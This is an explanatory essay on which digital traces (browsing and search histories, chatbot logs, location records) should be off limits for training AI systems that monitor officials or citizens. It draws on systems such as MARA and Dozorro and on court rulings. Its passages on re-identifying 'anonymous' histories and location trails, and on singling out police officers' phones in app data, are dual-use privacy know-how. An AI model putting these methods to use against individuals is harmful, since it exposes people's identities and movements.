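# Which digital traces should be off limits for training AI systems that monitor officials or citizens

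## What are digital traces, and how do they train monitoring systems?

A digital trace is a record of behaviour. People leave traces when they use a phone, browser, fitness tracker or social media account, and institutions create them when they record their dealings with a person, such as a police stop or a salary payment. Governments, employers, journalists and civic groups can use these records to build monitoring systems, which are AI systems that flag or score people, places or transactions for possible wrongdoing. These systems usually rely on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns associated with a known outcome in many past cases and applies them to new ones.

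Köbis, Starke and Rahwan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Anti-Corruption Tool (AI-ACT)*, asked which of these traces should be off limits for AI systems that fight corruption, the abuse of entrusted power for private gain. Such systems had until then drawn mainly on government data, leaks, citizens' reports and media text. The researchers expected them to use digital traces next, including data from self-tracking devices, social media communication, geospatial data and browser history, along with contextual data that show when, where and how somebody did something. They called for a broad public discussion of the limits but proposed none themselves. Köbis, Starke and Rahwan (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of using Artificial Intelligence to fight Corruption*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, repeated the call and added that research on how people weigh privacy against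 fighting corruption could help.

The 2021 paper suggested that an app for recording police stops could supply training data on abuse of power, with the time of day, the area and even the officer's physical appearance as possible predictors. The 2022 paper's examples were offices, regions and sectors. This difference matters greatly to the people being monitored, because a model that relies on appearance sends auditors after everyone who looks a certain way, rather than to a particular permit office. The preprint used facial images as its hard case. Developers had already built models to predict corruption risk from a face, though the preprint described such images as a highly contested and unreliable source.

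The preprint also divided the main question into smaller ones. Would people accept the use of a trace to detect past corruption but not to predict future corruption? Is the tool more acceptable when professional prosecutors use it internally? If the government is notoriously corrupt, would it be safer for journalists, civil society groups or ordinary citizens to use the tool? And does the public view these issues the same way as ethicists, policymakers and developers?

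Detection differs from prediction because it concerns something that already exists, such as an expense claim for a meal that never took place, so an investigator can check whether it is right. When a system predicts what an official who has done nothing yet will do, an investigator has nothing to check, but someone may still act on the prediction.

Traces also differ in whether people meant to leave them. *Entities of Interest* (Graus, 2017) separated active traces, which people leave deliberately (blog posts, tweets, forum posts), from passive traces, which they may leave unknowingly by clicking a link, typing a search query or visiting a website. This distinction alone can't settle which traces should be off limits, because a deliberate trace can reveal more than the person chose to share. A Facebook "like" is deliberate, but Graus noted that algorithms can infer from likes a person's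 politics, religion and even whether their parents were together during their childhood. The distinction also fits institutional records badly, because records such as disciplinary files are created by the institution rather than by the person they describe.

### From a record to a flag

MARA, a Brazilian system built to score federal officials for corruption risk, is an example of how digital traces are used to train a monitoring system. A civil servant at the Office of the Comptroller General (CGU), a federal anti-corruption agency, built it as a master's project. *Modelos Preditivos para Avaliação de Risco de Corrupção de Servidores Públicos Federais* (Silva Carvalho, 2015) describes each step.

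When an official joins a political party, a register records the membership. That entry is a log, and before a model can use it, the developer has to convert it into a feature, a number that describes the person. One of Silva Carvalho's features counts how often an official joined a party in September. The deadline for joining before an election usually fell in October, and he reasoned that a last-minute membership might serve the party's interests and not be spontaneous. The feature was therefore based on a theory about which memberships were suspicious before any model was trained.

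Other features came from payroll, audits, disciplinary files and the companies in which officials held a stake. The agency's specialists left sex, schooling and marital status out of the personnel data. But schooling and marital status still entered the feature set through the election records of officials who had run for office.

Next comes the label, the outcome that the model learns to predict. Silva Carvalho took it from a federal register of expelled officials: those whose expulsion rested on the corruption statute got a 1. Training then means comparing the labelled groups and giving each feature a weight. Odilla (2024), in *Unfairness in AI Anti-Corruption Tools*, reported that the developer tested thousands of attributes and kept 32. The final method was logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum

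z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₃₂x₃₂

where each x is a feature and each b a weight, and then squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If September memberships had a positive weight, every official with one would score higher than an otherwise identical colleague without one. The system flags officials who score above a cut-off, which somebody has to choose.

Once training has fixed the weights, the agency can begin operating the system by running new people's records through the formula. These people can be quite different from those in the training data. MARA was trained on data about officials who had already lost their posts and a comparison sample, but its purpose was to score a workforce of more than a million.

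For this reason, a law that restricts one stage may not restrict the other. If a law banned only training on location histories, an agency could still write a rule by hand, such as "flag any inspector whose phone spends the night at a contractor's house", and run it on everyone, because a handwritten rule needs no training. If a law banned only running location histories through a finished system, developers could still use old histories to find out which offices are risky, then monitor those offices using only their paperwork.

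In practice, though, allowing a trace at one stage creates pressure to allow it at the other. A model trained to use browsing history needs that history for every person it scores. Odilla also found that MARA's outputs became inputs for its further training, so one person's score could affect the weights the system used later.

### Who runs the system

MARA is an example of top-down monitoring, in which a government or employer watches its own people or the public. China's "Zero Trust" system, which cross-checked officials' bank and property records, is another. In bottom-up monitoring, citizens, journalists or civil society groups watch officials.

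Ukraine's Dozorro is the best-documented bottom-up example here. *The impact of the Prozorro procurement system on the Ukrainian economy* (Niewiadomska, 2025) describes it as a community of civic volunteers who analyse public contracts and flag high-risk deals. In 2018 the community got a machine-learning tool. *DOZORRO artificial intelligence to find violations in ProZorro* (Transparency International Ukraine, 2018) reports that the developers sent about 3,500 tenders to 20 experts, asked only whether each one carried risks, and used the answers as labels. They hid the sums and the names of the purchasing bodies to keep the answers objective. In operation, the tool sent risky-looking tenders to civil society groups, whose verdicts went back into the model. In the beta test it helped find 26% more tenders with an unfounded choice of winner and 298% more with signs of collusion between bidders.

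The state audit service, by contrast, checked tenders against 35 fixed indicators. Dozorro's developer, Volodymyr Flionts, argued that corrupt officials easily adapt to clear criteria and that a model without fixed formulas is harder for them to work around. However, honest officials cannot see such a model's criteria either.

Rosie, an even simpler system in Brazil, searches the published expense claims of members of congress for suspicious ones, tweets them and invites followers to investigate. Both Rosie and Dozorro use records created when officials spend public money, not data from anyone's phone, browser or wristband. A good deal of monitoring is possible with those records alone. But the systems can't detect wrongdoing that never appears in them, such as a cash bribe at a checkpoint, and the case for using personal traces is easiest to make for such cases.

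Who runs a system also affects which mistakes it can tolerate. Köbis and colleagues argued that top-down systems can tolerate more false alarms because a compliance officer checks each flag in private before anything happens, whereas a bottom-up system that publishes its suspicions can ruin an innocent person's reputation. This seems right, but it assumes that the private check works and that somebody can hold the checkers to account. One person involved in MARA told Odilla that a high score did not by itself open a disciplinary case, but could lead the agency to request an official's declaration of assets. Staff also kept the scores out of written reports because they worried that readers would misunderstand them. This spares innocent officials public shame, but it also leaves them nothing on paper to contest. In their 2022 article, Köbis and colleagues warned more broadly that top-down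 systems give power to whoever holds the data and the code, and that a government can turn an anti-corruption tool on its opponents.

### Labels for hidden wrongdoing

A spam filter has plenty of good labels because people can tell spam when they see it. Corruption is harder to label because those involved hide it, so the developer has to use a visible stand-in that is also affected by things other than corruption. Köbis and colleagues pointed out that media reports of corruption often reflect the freedom and quality of a country's press. Convictions depend on whom the authorities choose to pursue.

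MARA learns from past administrative expulsions, which officials impose after an internal inquiry and without a court, although it has been described as learning from convictions. Everyone else was labelled "not corrupt", including, as one insider complained to Odilla, people who had received lesser punishments such as fines and suspensions. Silva Carvalho acknowledged that the true status of the "not corrupt" group was unknown. He drew a random sample of about 300,000 people from it, some 60 times the number of expelled officials, and expected the model to classify some of them as corrupt because some of them would be.

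The expulsion records are biased too. In Brazil's federal service, officials investigate their own colleagues, many dislike the job, and the rate of punishment varies widely between agencies. Odilla concluded that MARA seems to indicate the risk of being punished for corruption, not necessarily the risk of being corrupt. U4's *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption*, a review from an anti-corruption resource centre, notes that a model trained on such labels focuses on staff from agencies with strong internal oversight. An agency that never punishes anyone supplies no examples of corruption, so its staff can appear low-risk.

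Researchers have also used audit findings as labels. Ash, Galletta and Giommoni, in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy*, trained a model on the budgets of Brazilian municipalities to predict auditors' findings of corruption. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (2025) uses a dictionary of terms for severe irregularities to build an index of how serious the corruption was from the full text of municipal audit reports. Audits have an advantage over expulsions because they can record a problem whether or not anyone loses a job over it. But these labels apply to a whole municipal government and don't identify who in it took the money, so they are of little help in scoring individuals from their phones.

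One technique for addressing the flaw in MARA, "positive-unlabelled" learning, treats the expelled as known cases of corruption and everyone else as unknown rather than innocent. One of Odilla's interviewees thought it would compensate for the missing information. It could not fully do so if the expelled are an unrepresentative sample of the corrupt, as the uneven punishment across agencies suggests.

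### How many flags are right

Even with perfect labels, a model can produce more false flags than correct ones when wrongdoing is rare. Suppose 1% of 100,000 officials are corrupt, and a model catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 800 of the 1,000 corrupt officials and 4,950 of the 99,000 others. Investigators therefore receive 5,750 names, of which only about 14% belong to corrupt officials.

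In general, if p is the share of people who are corrupt, s the share of those whom the model catches, and f the share of the rest whom it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If the corruption rate were 10% instead of 1%, 64% of the same model's flags would be correct. At 1%, the false positive rate f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8% for half the flags to be correct.

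MARA's published results need reading in this light. Silva Carvalho reported that the final model caught about 85% of the corrupt group, that about 81% of its flags were right, and that it classified about 83% of cases correctly. Put 100 expelled officials into the test. The model catches 85 and misses 15, and if 81% of its flags are right, it also flags about 20 others. That makes 35 errors, and 35 errors are 17% of about 206 cases. So, if all three figures describe the same test data, roughly half the people in it had been expelled, and the model wrongly flagged about 19% of the other half. Among the 100,000 officials of the example, a model like that would produce 850 correct flags and nearly 19,000 wrong ones. About 4% of its flags would be right. (Some of the "wrong" ones would be corrupt officials whom nobody had caught, but the labels give no way of telling which.)

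This arithmetic is also the best argument for allowing more traces. If location histories cut the false-flag rate in the example from 5% to 1%, almost 4,000 fewer innocent officials would be flagged, and about 45% of flags would be right. A privacy rule that excluded those histories would then harm innocent people. But measuring the improvement requires knowing who is innocent, and labels like MARA's cannot distinguish innocent officials from corrupt ones who haven't been caught.

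### Consent, purpose, sensitivity and context

Four ideas from privacy law and ethics recur in arguments over which traces should be off limits. The example of the official who joined a party in September can illustrate all four, with European Union law as the standard.

EU law defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous agreement to a use of one's data. An official who agreed to join a party has not agreed to be scored for corruption. Similarly, a person who gave researchers a copy of their platform data for one project would not have agreed to its use in another.

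Under purpose limitation, an organisation that collects data for one stated purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. Party registers exist so that elections can run properly. It is debatable whether using them to check officials for corruption is compatible with that purpose. Both uses serve clean government, but few people who sign up to a party expect their registration to be used in corruption checks.

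EU law gives stricter protection to special category data, which include data on health, ethnicity, sexual orientation, religious belief and political opinion. Party membership reveals political opinion, so the September entry would fall under a general ban on processing, with a list of exceptions. That ban would not cover a count of salary payments, even if the count predicted expulsion equally well.

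Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, holds that a breach occurs when information flows against the norms of the setting it came from. Identifying one depends on who passes what to whom, about whom, and on what terms. A breach can involve information that many people already know. An official's colleagues may all know which party she belongs to without any norm being broken. If that fact goes to an anti-corruption agency and raises a score she will never see, the recipient and the terms have changed, and whether this is a breach depends on whether the norms under which she joined the party allow it.

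## Should browsing and search histories be off limits?

Several parties hold different records of what a person reads online. The browser keeps the full address of every page and the time of each visit. A browser add-on, such as an ad blocker, can collect the same list if the user lets it read pages. The internet provider sees less, because most websites encrypt their traffic. It can usually tell that a customer connected to a health charity's site at 11 p.m., but not which illness they read about. A search engine receives the search terms and ties them to an account, or at least to an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. An employer can see roughly what a provider sees for traffic on its network, and can also decrypt the pages if it has put its own security certificate on a work laptop.

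Companies also track people who never chose to visit their sites. *Replication* (Bird, Segall and Lopatka, 2020), a study by researchers at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, found content from Google's parent company on 9,823 of the 10,000 sites its participants visited most.

Even the provider's limited view reveals a lot. Suppose a procurement officer visits the domains (site names, such as example.org) of a divorce lawyer, a fertility clinic, a job board and a charity that advises whistleblowers, all in one week. Someone could guess what is happening in her life without seeing the pages, and her employer might be most interested in the whistleblower charity. The median participant in the Mozilla study visited 34 different domains in two weeks, so such a list is also short enough to read in a minute.

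But a domain on one of these lists doesn't prove that anybody read anything there. Britain's official *Communications data code of practice* (2025) warns that a provider's records include connections that apps and browsers make automatically.

### Can a history identify its owner?

People may still be identifiable if an agency removes their names from browsing histories before training a model on them. In the best-known failure of this approach, the internet company AOL published millions of search queries in 2006 with numbers in place of usernames, and reporters traced one of the numbers to a woman in Georgia from her searches. *Semantic Identification of Web Browsing Sessions* (2017) cites the episode as proof that techniques exist for identifying people from supposedly anonymous searches.

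Queries often contain names and places, so perhaps that isn't surprising. The Mozilla researchers tested whether bare lists of domains could do the same job. About 52,000 Firefox users agreed to share their browsing in the summer of 2019. The researchers collected a week of data, paused for a week and then collected another. They treated each week as a set of domains, ignoring how often someone visited each one, and measured how far apart two sets were:

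distance = 1 − (domains in both sets ÷ domains in either set)

If someone visits 40 domains in the first week and 50 in the second, with 30 in common, the distance between the two lists is 0.5, because 30 of the 60 domains appear in only one list. A stranger's 50 domains might share only five with the first list, for a distance of about 0.94. For each first-week list, the researchers picked the closest second-week list and checked whether it came from the same browser.

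Among the 19,263 users who had visited more than 50 domains, this simple method was right about half the time. It was right for over 80% of users with more than 150 domains, although it had to pick them out of a smaller pool of 1,766. Bird and colleagues thought their figures underestimated what companies could achieve, because they had left out the timing and frequency of visits.

The researchers also found that a unique history cannot always be recognised later. When they cut the lists down to the 100 most popular sites, more than 90% were still unique, but they could match fewer than 10% across the two weeks. When they replaced domains with 281 categories, such as types of news or shopping, about 97% of the lists were unique, but the match rate for users with more than 50 domains fell to 8%. An agency could reduce the risk considerably by training on categories, though "health" or "religion"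 would still be sensitive for anyone it identified.

Habits make browsing histories easier to match to people. In *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web*, Oliveira, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied 2,148 German internet users over one month in 2018 and found they could single out 95% of users by their four most visited sites. They then split the data into two periods and tried to match people across them. With ten hours of browsing, they matched 60% of users using five domains, 80% using ten and 90% using twenty.

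Neither team tested a pool of millions, and matching gets harder as the pool grows. Matching two histories identifies someone only if one of them already has a name attached, and internet providers and employers are the most likely to hold named histories. A ministry with logs of its own 2,000 employees would be well placed to pick them out of any "anonymous" histories it received.

### What the law allows

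The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, brought a case against the antivirus company Avast over the sale of browsing histories. According to Hunton's *FTC Announces $16.5 Million Settlement Against UK Service Provider*, the agency alleged Avast had collected browsing data through its extensions and antivirus software since at least 2014, kept the data indefinitely and sold them without proper notice or consent. Avast had promised that its products would protect people from tracking. The FTC said a subsidiary, Jumpshot, had passed the data to more than 100 third parties.

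Digital Policy Alert's *Finalised order in FTC investigation into Avast* dates the final order to 26 June 2024. The order required Avast to pay $16.5 million and barred it from selling or licensing browsing data for advertising. Avast also had to delete the data it had transferred to Jumpshot and any products or algorithms derived from that data. The requirement to delete derived algorithms matters most for training, because deleting a dataset doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it. However, the order settles a case against one company over broken promises and missing consent. It does not establish that browsing histories are unfit for training in general, nor does it settle whether government agencies may buy them.

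In Britain, by contrast, a minister with a judge's approval can order internet providers to store customers' "internet connection records" for up to a year, the BBC reported. These records can show which site or app a customer connected to, when, and how much data passed in each direction, but not which pages the customer read. The government's *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) identified no other country in Europe or the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that required this. It also described the rollout as slow and costly.

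British law originally let investigators use the records mainly to examine the internet use of a known person or device, or to find out who had used a known service at a known time. The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* added Condition D, which lets them ask who used one or more specified services during a specified period. The review had supported the change with an example from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency: simultaneous connections from one device to banking apps and a fraudster's control server may indicate fraud. Only the intelligence services and the National Crime Agency may use Condition D, and where the purpose concerns crime, the crime must be serious. Under the code, they should also allow for journalists, academics and people who reach an illegal site by accident.

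American police have a similar tool for searches, called a reverse keyword warrant. They use it to ask a search engine for everyone who looked up a particular phrase, then trace the IP addresses to a suspect. Two state supreme courts have ruled on the practice, with different results.

*People v. Seymour* arose from a Denver house fire that killed five people. Police had asked Google who had searched for the address beforehand. In 2023 the Colorado Supreme Court recognised a privacy interest in search history under the state's constitution. It treated the warrant as flawed but let prosecutors use the evidence because, as TechSpot notes, it found that the police had acted in good faith.

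In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, Pennsylvania police were investigating a sexual assault at a remote house that couldn't be seen from the road, and they suspected that the attacker had researched the victim. Criminal Legal News' *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Opinion Announcing the Judgment of the Court* recounts that police asked Google for all searches for her name or address in the preceding week. Google found two searches for the address from hours before the attack, and police traced them to John Kurtz's home. DNA from a discarded cigarette matched, and he confessed to that assault and four others.

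The court upheld his conviction on 16 December 2025, holding that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what Bloomberg Law's *Pennsylvania Allows Warrantless Use of Google Searches on Person* (2025) describes as general, unprotected searches. The lead opinion relied on the third-party doctrine, the American rule that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they hand to a company. No majority agreed on that reasoning, so the opinion is weaker as precedent than the result suggests. For The Defense's *Searching Can Get You Searched* (2026) stresses the word "unprotected", which may mean the ruling doesn't cover people who take steps to hide their searches.

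### The case for a complete ban

People often search for something before they have decided what they think about it, and long before they act. The legal scholar Neil Richards uses the term "intellectual privacy" for people's need to read and explore ideas without being watched. On this view, a browsing history differs from an expense claim because it records curiosity and worry rather than conduct. An official who reads about how shell companies hide bribes may be planning to take a bribe, but she may also have just been offered one, or be an auditor.

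The people who search most about bribery could well be those whose job is to stop it, and a model would have trouble telling them apart from people involved in it. To learn the difference, it would need histories with reliable labels, and the labels for corruption are poor, as MARA's were.

Fear of being watched may also change what people read. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed the scale of the US government's internet surveillance, and researchers used the date as a natural experiment. Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism. Views dropped abruptly after the disclosures, and their rising trend reversed. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), asked people to rate how sensitive 282 search terms were, then followed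 Google search volumes for those terms in eleven countries. Searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, searches for personally embarrassing terms fell as well.

These studies measured total traffic, so they can't show why any one person stopped reading. Interest in terrorism was probably also unusually high that spring because of the Boston Marathon bombing in April, so some decline would have followed anyway. Still, both sources of data moved in the same direction, and the search study found the effect where we would expect it if people feared the government. I would be surprised if that fear caused none of the decline.

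It is less clear whether *training* alone would have this effect. Someone might not mind if their history slightly adjusted a model's weights and nobody ever looked them up. But they would have to believe that the agency would do nothing else with their history, and the agency would get little use from the model without running it on somebody's history.

### Suspects and work machines

A complete ban would hinder some investigations. *Kurtz* is a difficult case for supporters of a ban, because search records led police to a man who had assaulted five women. The British code gives more ordinary examples, such as finding out how a suspected people trafficker communicates with victims and books travel, or which travel and map services a missing person used.

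None of this requires training on everyone's histories. When investigators already have a suspect, they need that person's records and a specific question. Condition D doesn't require a trained model either, since an investigator chooses the services and the period by hand. A reverse keyword warrant does involve everyone, because the search engine has to check all its users' queries for the phrase, but this takes only a simple text search. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that wants to end these warrants, argued in *Kurtz* that they violate the privacy of countless innocent people. A ban on training wouldn't stop these searches, so addressing that complaint would require a limit on operation.

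The number of innocent people a reverse search exposes depends heavily on the phrase. Few strangers have a reason to look up a remote house in a given week, but a warrant for everyone who searched "how to hide money from an audit" would identify students, accountants and novelists, and perhaps a few criminals.

Insider-threat monitoring is a harder exception. Employers use it to look for staff who steal data or abuse their access, and many of these systems work by learning what is normal on a network and flagging departures from it. An employee who suddenly visits file-sharing sites at night, a week before resigning, would stand out. To learn what is normal, the system has to train on the logs of colleagues who have done nothing wrong. So this exception does require training on many innocent people, but only on what they do on their employer's machines, and not on what they read at home.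 (How much of this officials in particular should accept is a matter for the section on their privacy.)

There are alternatives to collecting employees' browsing histories. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division published artificial logs of logins, emails, file use and web visits, including those of simulated wrongdoers, so that researchers could develop detectors without real employees' data. Artificial staff are probably more predictable than real ones, so a detector built on them would need testing before anyone relied on it. An employer can also write rules about large file transfers without recording which news sites people read.

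Banning training would mainly mean losing the chance to discover patterns that no investigator has thought of. A model might find some combination of sites that identifies child abusers better than any list an expert could write. But training it would require the histories of many innocent people for comparison, and the agency would then have to run the model on the public. Suppose that 5,000 of 50 million internet users are offenders, and that the model catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 4,000 offenders and about 50,000 innocent people. The most careful offenders would also be the most likely to escape, because people increasingly have ways to browse without revealing their IP addresses, according to the 2023 review.

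The case for banning training on the general public's histories therefore looks strong, and a ban would leave the named-suspect exception in place. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, the British oversight body, considered a similar question in its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). The 2024 Act created lighter rules for bulk datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, and a draft code suggested that using data to build and test machine learning models could be relevant to whether a dataset qualified. The Commissioner agreed, but added that, depending on the model's purpose, this use might count against applying the lighter rules.

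### Chatbot conversations

People now ask chatbots many of the questions they used to type into a search engine, and chatbot logs can reveal much more than search histories. A search for "whistleblower protection" doesn't show why the person made it. Someone asking a chatbot might explain that her director told her to approve a false invoice, paste in the invoice and ask for help with a letter. Removing her account name from that log would not make it anonymous, because the conversation would still identify her, her director and the contract.

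She may also be unable to have it erased. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted, as potential evidence in copyright litigation brought by *The New York Times* and others. The order showed that a court can override a company's deletion policy, although it had nothing to do with monitoring users and the general duty to keep new logs ended that September.

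The arguments about search histories apply to chatbot logs with little change. Police could ask a chatbot company for everyone who had mentioned an address, and a court that followed the reasoning in *Kurtz* might hold that users had given up their privacy by typing it. A conversation could be better evidence about a suspect than a search because it may contain a plan, but it could also contain a plot for a novel or a frightened person's questions about whether something they had already done was illegal. If an agency may not train on search histories but may train on chatbot logs, a person's protection depends on whether they typed their question into a search engine or a chatbot.

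## How should location and self-tracking records be treated?

Search engines and chatbots record what people type, but a phone produces location records even when no one is using it. It regularly connects to a nearby antenna, and the phone company logs which antenna and when. These logs are more precise where antennas are closer together. In one American robbery investigation, the logs recorded the suspect's location about 101 times a day, each time to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles.

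The phone can work out its position much more exactly from GPS satellites, Wi-Fi networks and Bluetooth beacons. According to the US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Google's Location History service combined these signals to log a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. Other apps also collect positions, and many pass them to advertising companies along with the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same device in different apps. The code contains no name, but it stays the same until the owner resets or disables it, so a data broker can use it to join a phone's positions into one trail.

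Interpreting a location trail takes little skill. The place where a phone spends most nights is probably its owner's home, and where it spends most weekdays is probably a workplace. A stop at a mosque every Friday suggests that the owner is Muslim, and daily visits to a radiotherapy unit suggest cancer. A single stop is harder to interpret, because a person at a clinic could be a patient, a cleaner or someone driving a patient home. Phone antenna records also may not distinguish the clinic from the café next door.

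Location trails also show who meets whom. An investigator would want to know that a building inspector and a contractor spend their evenings in the same restaurant. But the same analysis would also identify a civil servant who meets a journalist, and a corrupt ministry might be more interested in finding her than in catching the inspector and the contractor.

### Why removing names fails

De Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records had no names and gave only the nearest antenna and the hour. The researchers picked a few random points from a person's trail, each a place and a time, and checked whether anyone else's trail contained all of them. Four points were enough to single out 95% of people.

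Somebody could get four location points from geotagged posts, a few receipts or a colleague's memory. Whoever collects them already knows whose they are, and can match them to a location record to find the rest of that person's movements. An employer could start with just the person's home and work addresses. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites research in which matching those addresses to the two antennas a phone used most was enough to identify up to 35% of a network's users.

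One objection is that a million and a half people is a small crowd. In a dataset covering a whole country, more people would have a double. Khaled El Emam, a privacy researcher, and his colleagues estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of roughly 20 million. Their method assumed that a share α of people were unique and that everyone else had exactly one twin with an identical trail. In a sample containing a fraction q of the population, a person with a twin looks unique whenever the twin is missing from the sample, so

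apparent uniqueness = α + (1 − α)(1 − q)

Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested this in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, using three months of records from a million people. In a sample of 200,000 (q = 0.2), two points singled out 86%. From 0.86, the formula gives α = 0.3, which means two points should single out 30% of the full million, but they actually singled out about 70%. The method underestimates because real trails rarely come in identical pairs, and the researchers proved that it always gives the lowest possible estimate.

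Their model estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a population of 60 million. Because this was an extrapolation from one million people, they also calculated a lower bound, which was only 22% with four points but 87% with five. The share varies between places. In Shenzhen, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people and that further points added little. Phone users there called less often than Americans, and a phone that logs fewer positions is harder to single out.

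Publishers of mobility data have also made simpler mistakes. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes a release of New York taxi journeys with disguised cab numbers. Outsiders worked out the real numbers and could then track celebrities by matching journeys to paparazzi photographs that showed the cab's number.

Making location records coarser protects people less than one might expect. De Montjoye and colleagues found that the uniqueness of location traces falls roughly with the tenth root of resolution, so making the records ten times coarser would reduce it by only about a fifth. *YJMob100K*, a public dataset of 100,000 phone users in Japan, reports positions in 500-metre squares and half-hour slots, which is finer than the records in which Farzanehfar and colleagues could single out nearly everyone. Its publishers also hid the dates and the name of the city, which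 makes the records harder to match with outside information, although the city's name is difficult to hide when the data trace the outline of its streets and suburbs.

### What counting people instead of following them can fix

An agency may not need records of each person's movements. A phone company can count the phones in each area every hour and give the agency only the counts. No row describes a single person, so nobody can look up where a particular official slept.

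Counts of people in an area can still reveal where individuals are. If an area contains one farmhouse, its night-time count shows whether the farmer is at home. Fengli Xu and colleagues, in *Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (2017), rebuilt individual trails from hourly counts with 73% to 91% accuracy. Most people stay put at night and move only a short way in an hour, so the researchers could link each hour's counts to the next and then join the days together by matching routines. The rebuilt trails had no names attached, but trails are easy to match to names. A phone company can reduce the danger by withholding small counts, using larger areas and adding random noise, though this makes the data less accurate.

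Counting doesn't protect people from decisions about the area where they live, though. *Once Upon a Crime* (Bogomolov, Lepri and colleagues, 2014) used counts to forecast crime in London. The phone company Telefónica supplied hourly estimates, over three weeks, of how many people were in each of 124,119 small areas, split by sex, age group and whether they lived there, worked there or were visiting. The researchers turned these into about 6,000 features, such as how much the share of people at home varied from day to day, and added 68 official statistics. They kept the 68 most useful of all these features and trained a random forest, a method in which many decision trees vote on the answer.

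The model predicted whether an area had more recorded crimes than the median in January 2013. On areas held back from training, it was right 69.54% of the time. A model using official statistics alone managed 62.18%, and guessing "high crime" everywhere would have scored 53.15%. A model using the phone data without any official statistics reached 68.37%, nearly as high as the full model.

This is a real but modest improvement. The "hotspot" category was broad, because the cutoff was the median of five crimes a month and about half of the areas counted. The phone data also ran to 5 January, so the model was partly forecasting a month that had already begun. The researchers didn't compare it with the obvious alternative of assuming that December's worst areas would also be January's. They argued that their method could find risky places with no recent recorded crime, which would be useful where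 people seldom report it. But the model learned from recorded crime, so it would also learn any gaps in the reporting.

When the model flags one of these areas, a resident may get more police patrols or stops because of how her neighbours' phones move around, even though the flag reveals nothing secret about her. Whether that harms her depends on what the police do with the flag, which anonymity rules don't cover.

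### Following the police

In *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of trace to study officials. They wanted to know where American police officers spend their shifts, which few departments record in detail and even fewer disclose. They obtained ten months of 2017 location data on more than 50 million phones from SafeGraph, a company that dealt in data collected through apps.

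The data contained no names or occupations, so the researchers had to work out which phones belonged to officers. They drew boundaries around the roofs of 316 police buildings in 21 large cities and picked out phones that appeared inside on at least five days in a month. They took each phone's home to be the grid square of about 150 metres where it appeared most often apart from the station. They then looked for shifts, in which a phone left home, went to the station, moved around the city, returned to the station and went home again. They identified 9,833 likely patrol officers, whose shifts averaged about eight hours.

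The method seems to have worked. The number of officers it found in each city correlated very closely with FBI figures for the size of the city's force (0.98), and its estimates of where New York's officers lived matched police records fairly well (0.71).

Officers spent 0.36% more time in a neighbourhood for each extra percentage point of Black residents. When the researchers compared neighbourhoods only within the same city, the gap grew to about 0.5%. Population, income, education, homicides and a measure of civic engagement explained around a third of that gap. In six cities with public arrest data, differences in police presence accounted statistically for 57% of the higher arrest rate in neighbourhoods with more Black residents. UCLA Anderson Review reports that race generally made no difference to where officers were in the first hour of a shift, but more of them went into Black neighbourhoods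 around the third hour. This pattern may reflect choices made during the shift rather than beat assignments.

The extra patrols may still have been justified. Homicides are a rough measure of how much policing a neighbourhood needs, and the researchers did not try to judge how much policing would be best. But they measured something that police departments had mostly kept private or never measured, and did so without needing a department's permission. The result also matters for anyone training a model on arrests, because the model would partly learn where officers had chosen to go.

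A blanket ban on analysing location trails would have prevented this study, but the study's method can also be used to find police officers' homes. A gang with the same data could do so using only the first two steps. Chen and colleagues reported their results by neighbourhood and named nobody, although an appendix plots the movements of one likely Los Angeles officer. Neither the officers nor the other 50 million or so phone owners whose trails the researchers had to search had agreed to take part.

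Some checks on the police don't need individual location trails. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) re-examined New York's "stop and frisk" records, which cover more than five million stops between 2003 and 2013, using anonymised phone data added up by area. Someone testing for bias needs to know who was on the street and could have been stopped. Census figures count only residents, so they are a poor guide to who is in a business district at noon. Area counts are enough to correct for this, but they wouldn't have been enough for Chen and colleagues, who had to find the officers in the data first. A data company could, however, run that search on its own machines and release only the totals, so researchers never held the trails.

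### What American courts have decided

The robbery investigation with 101 positions a day led to *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained Timothy Carpenter's antenna records from his phone companies without a warrant, and the records placed him near a string of robberies. The Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches. It refused to apply the third-party doctrine, which the lead opinion in *Kurtz* later applied to search queries. The Court reasoned that people can hardly avoid carrying phones, so they don't share their movements with a phone company in any meaningful sense.

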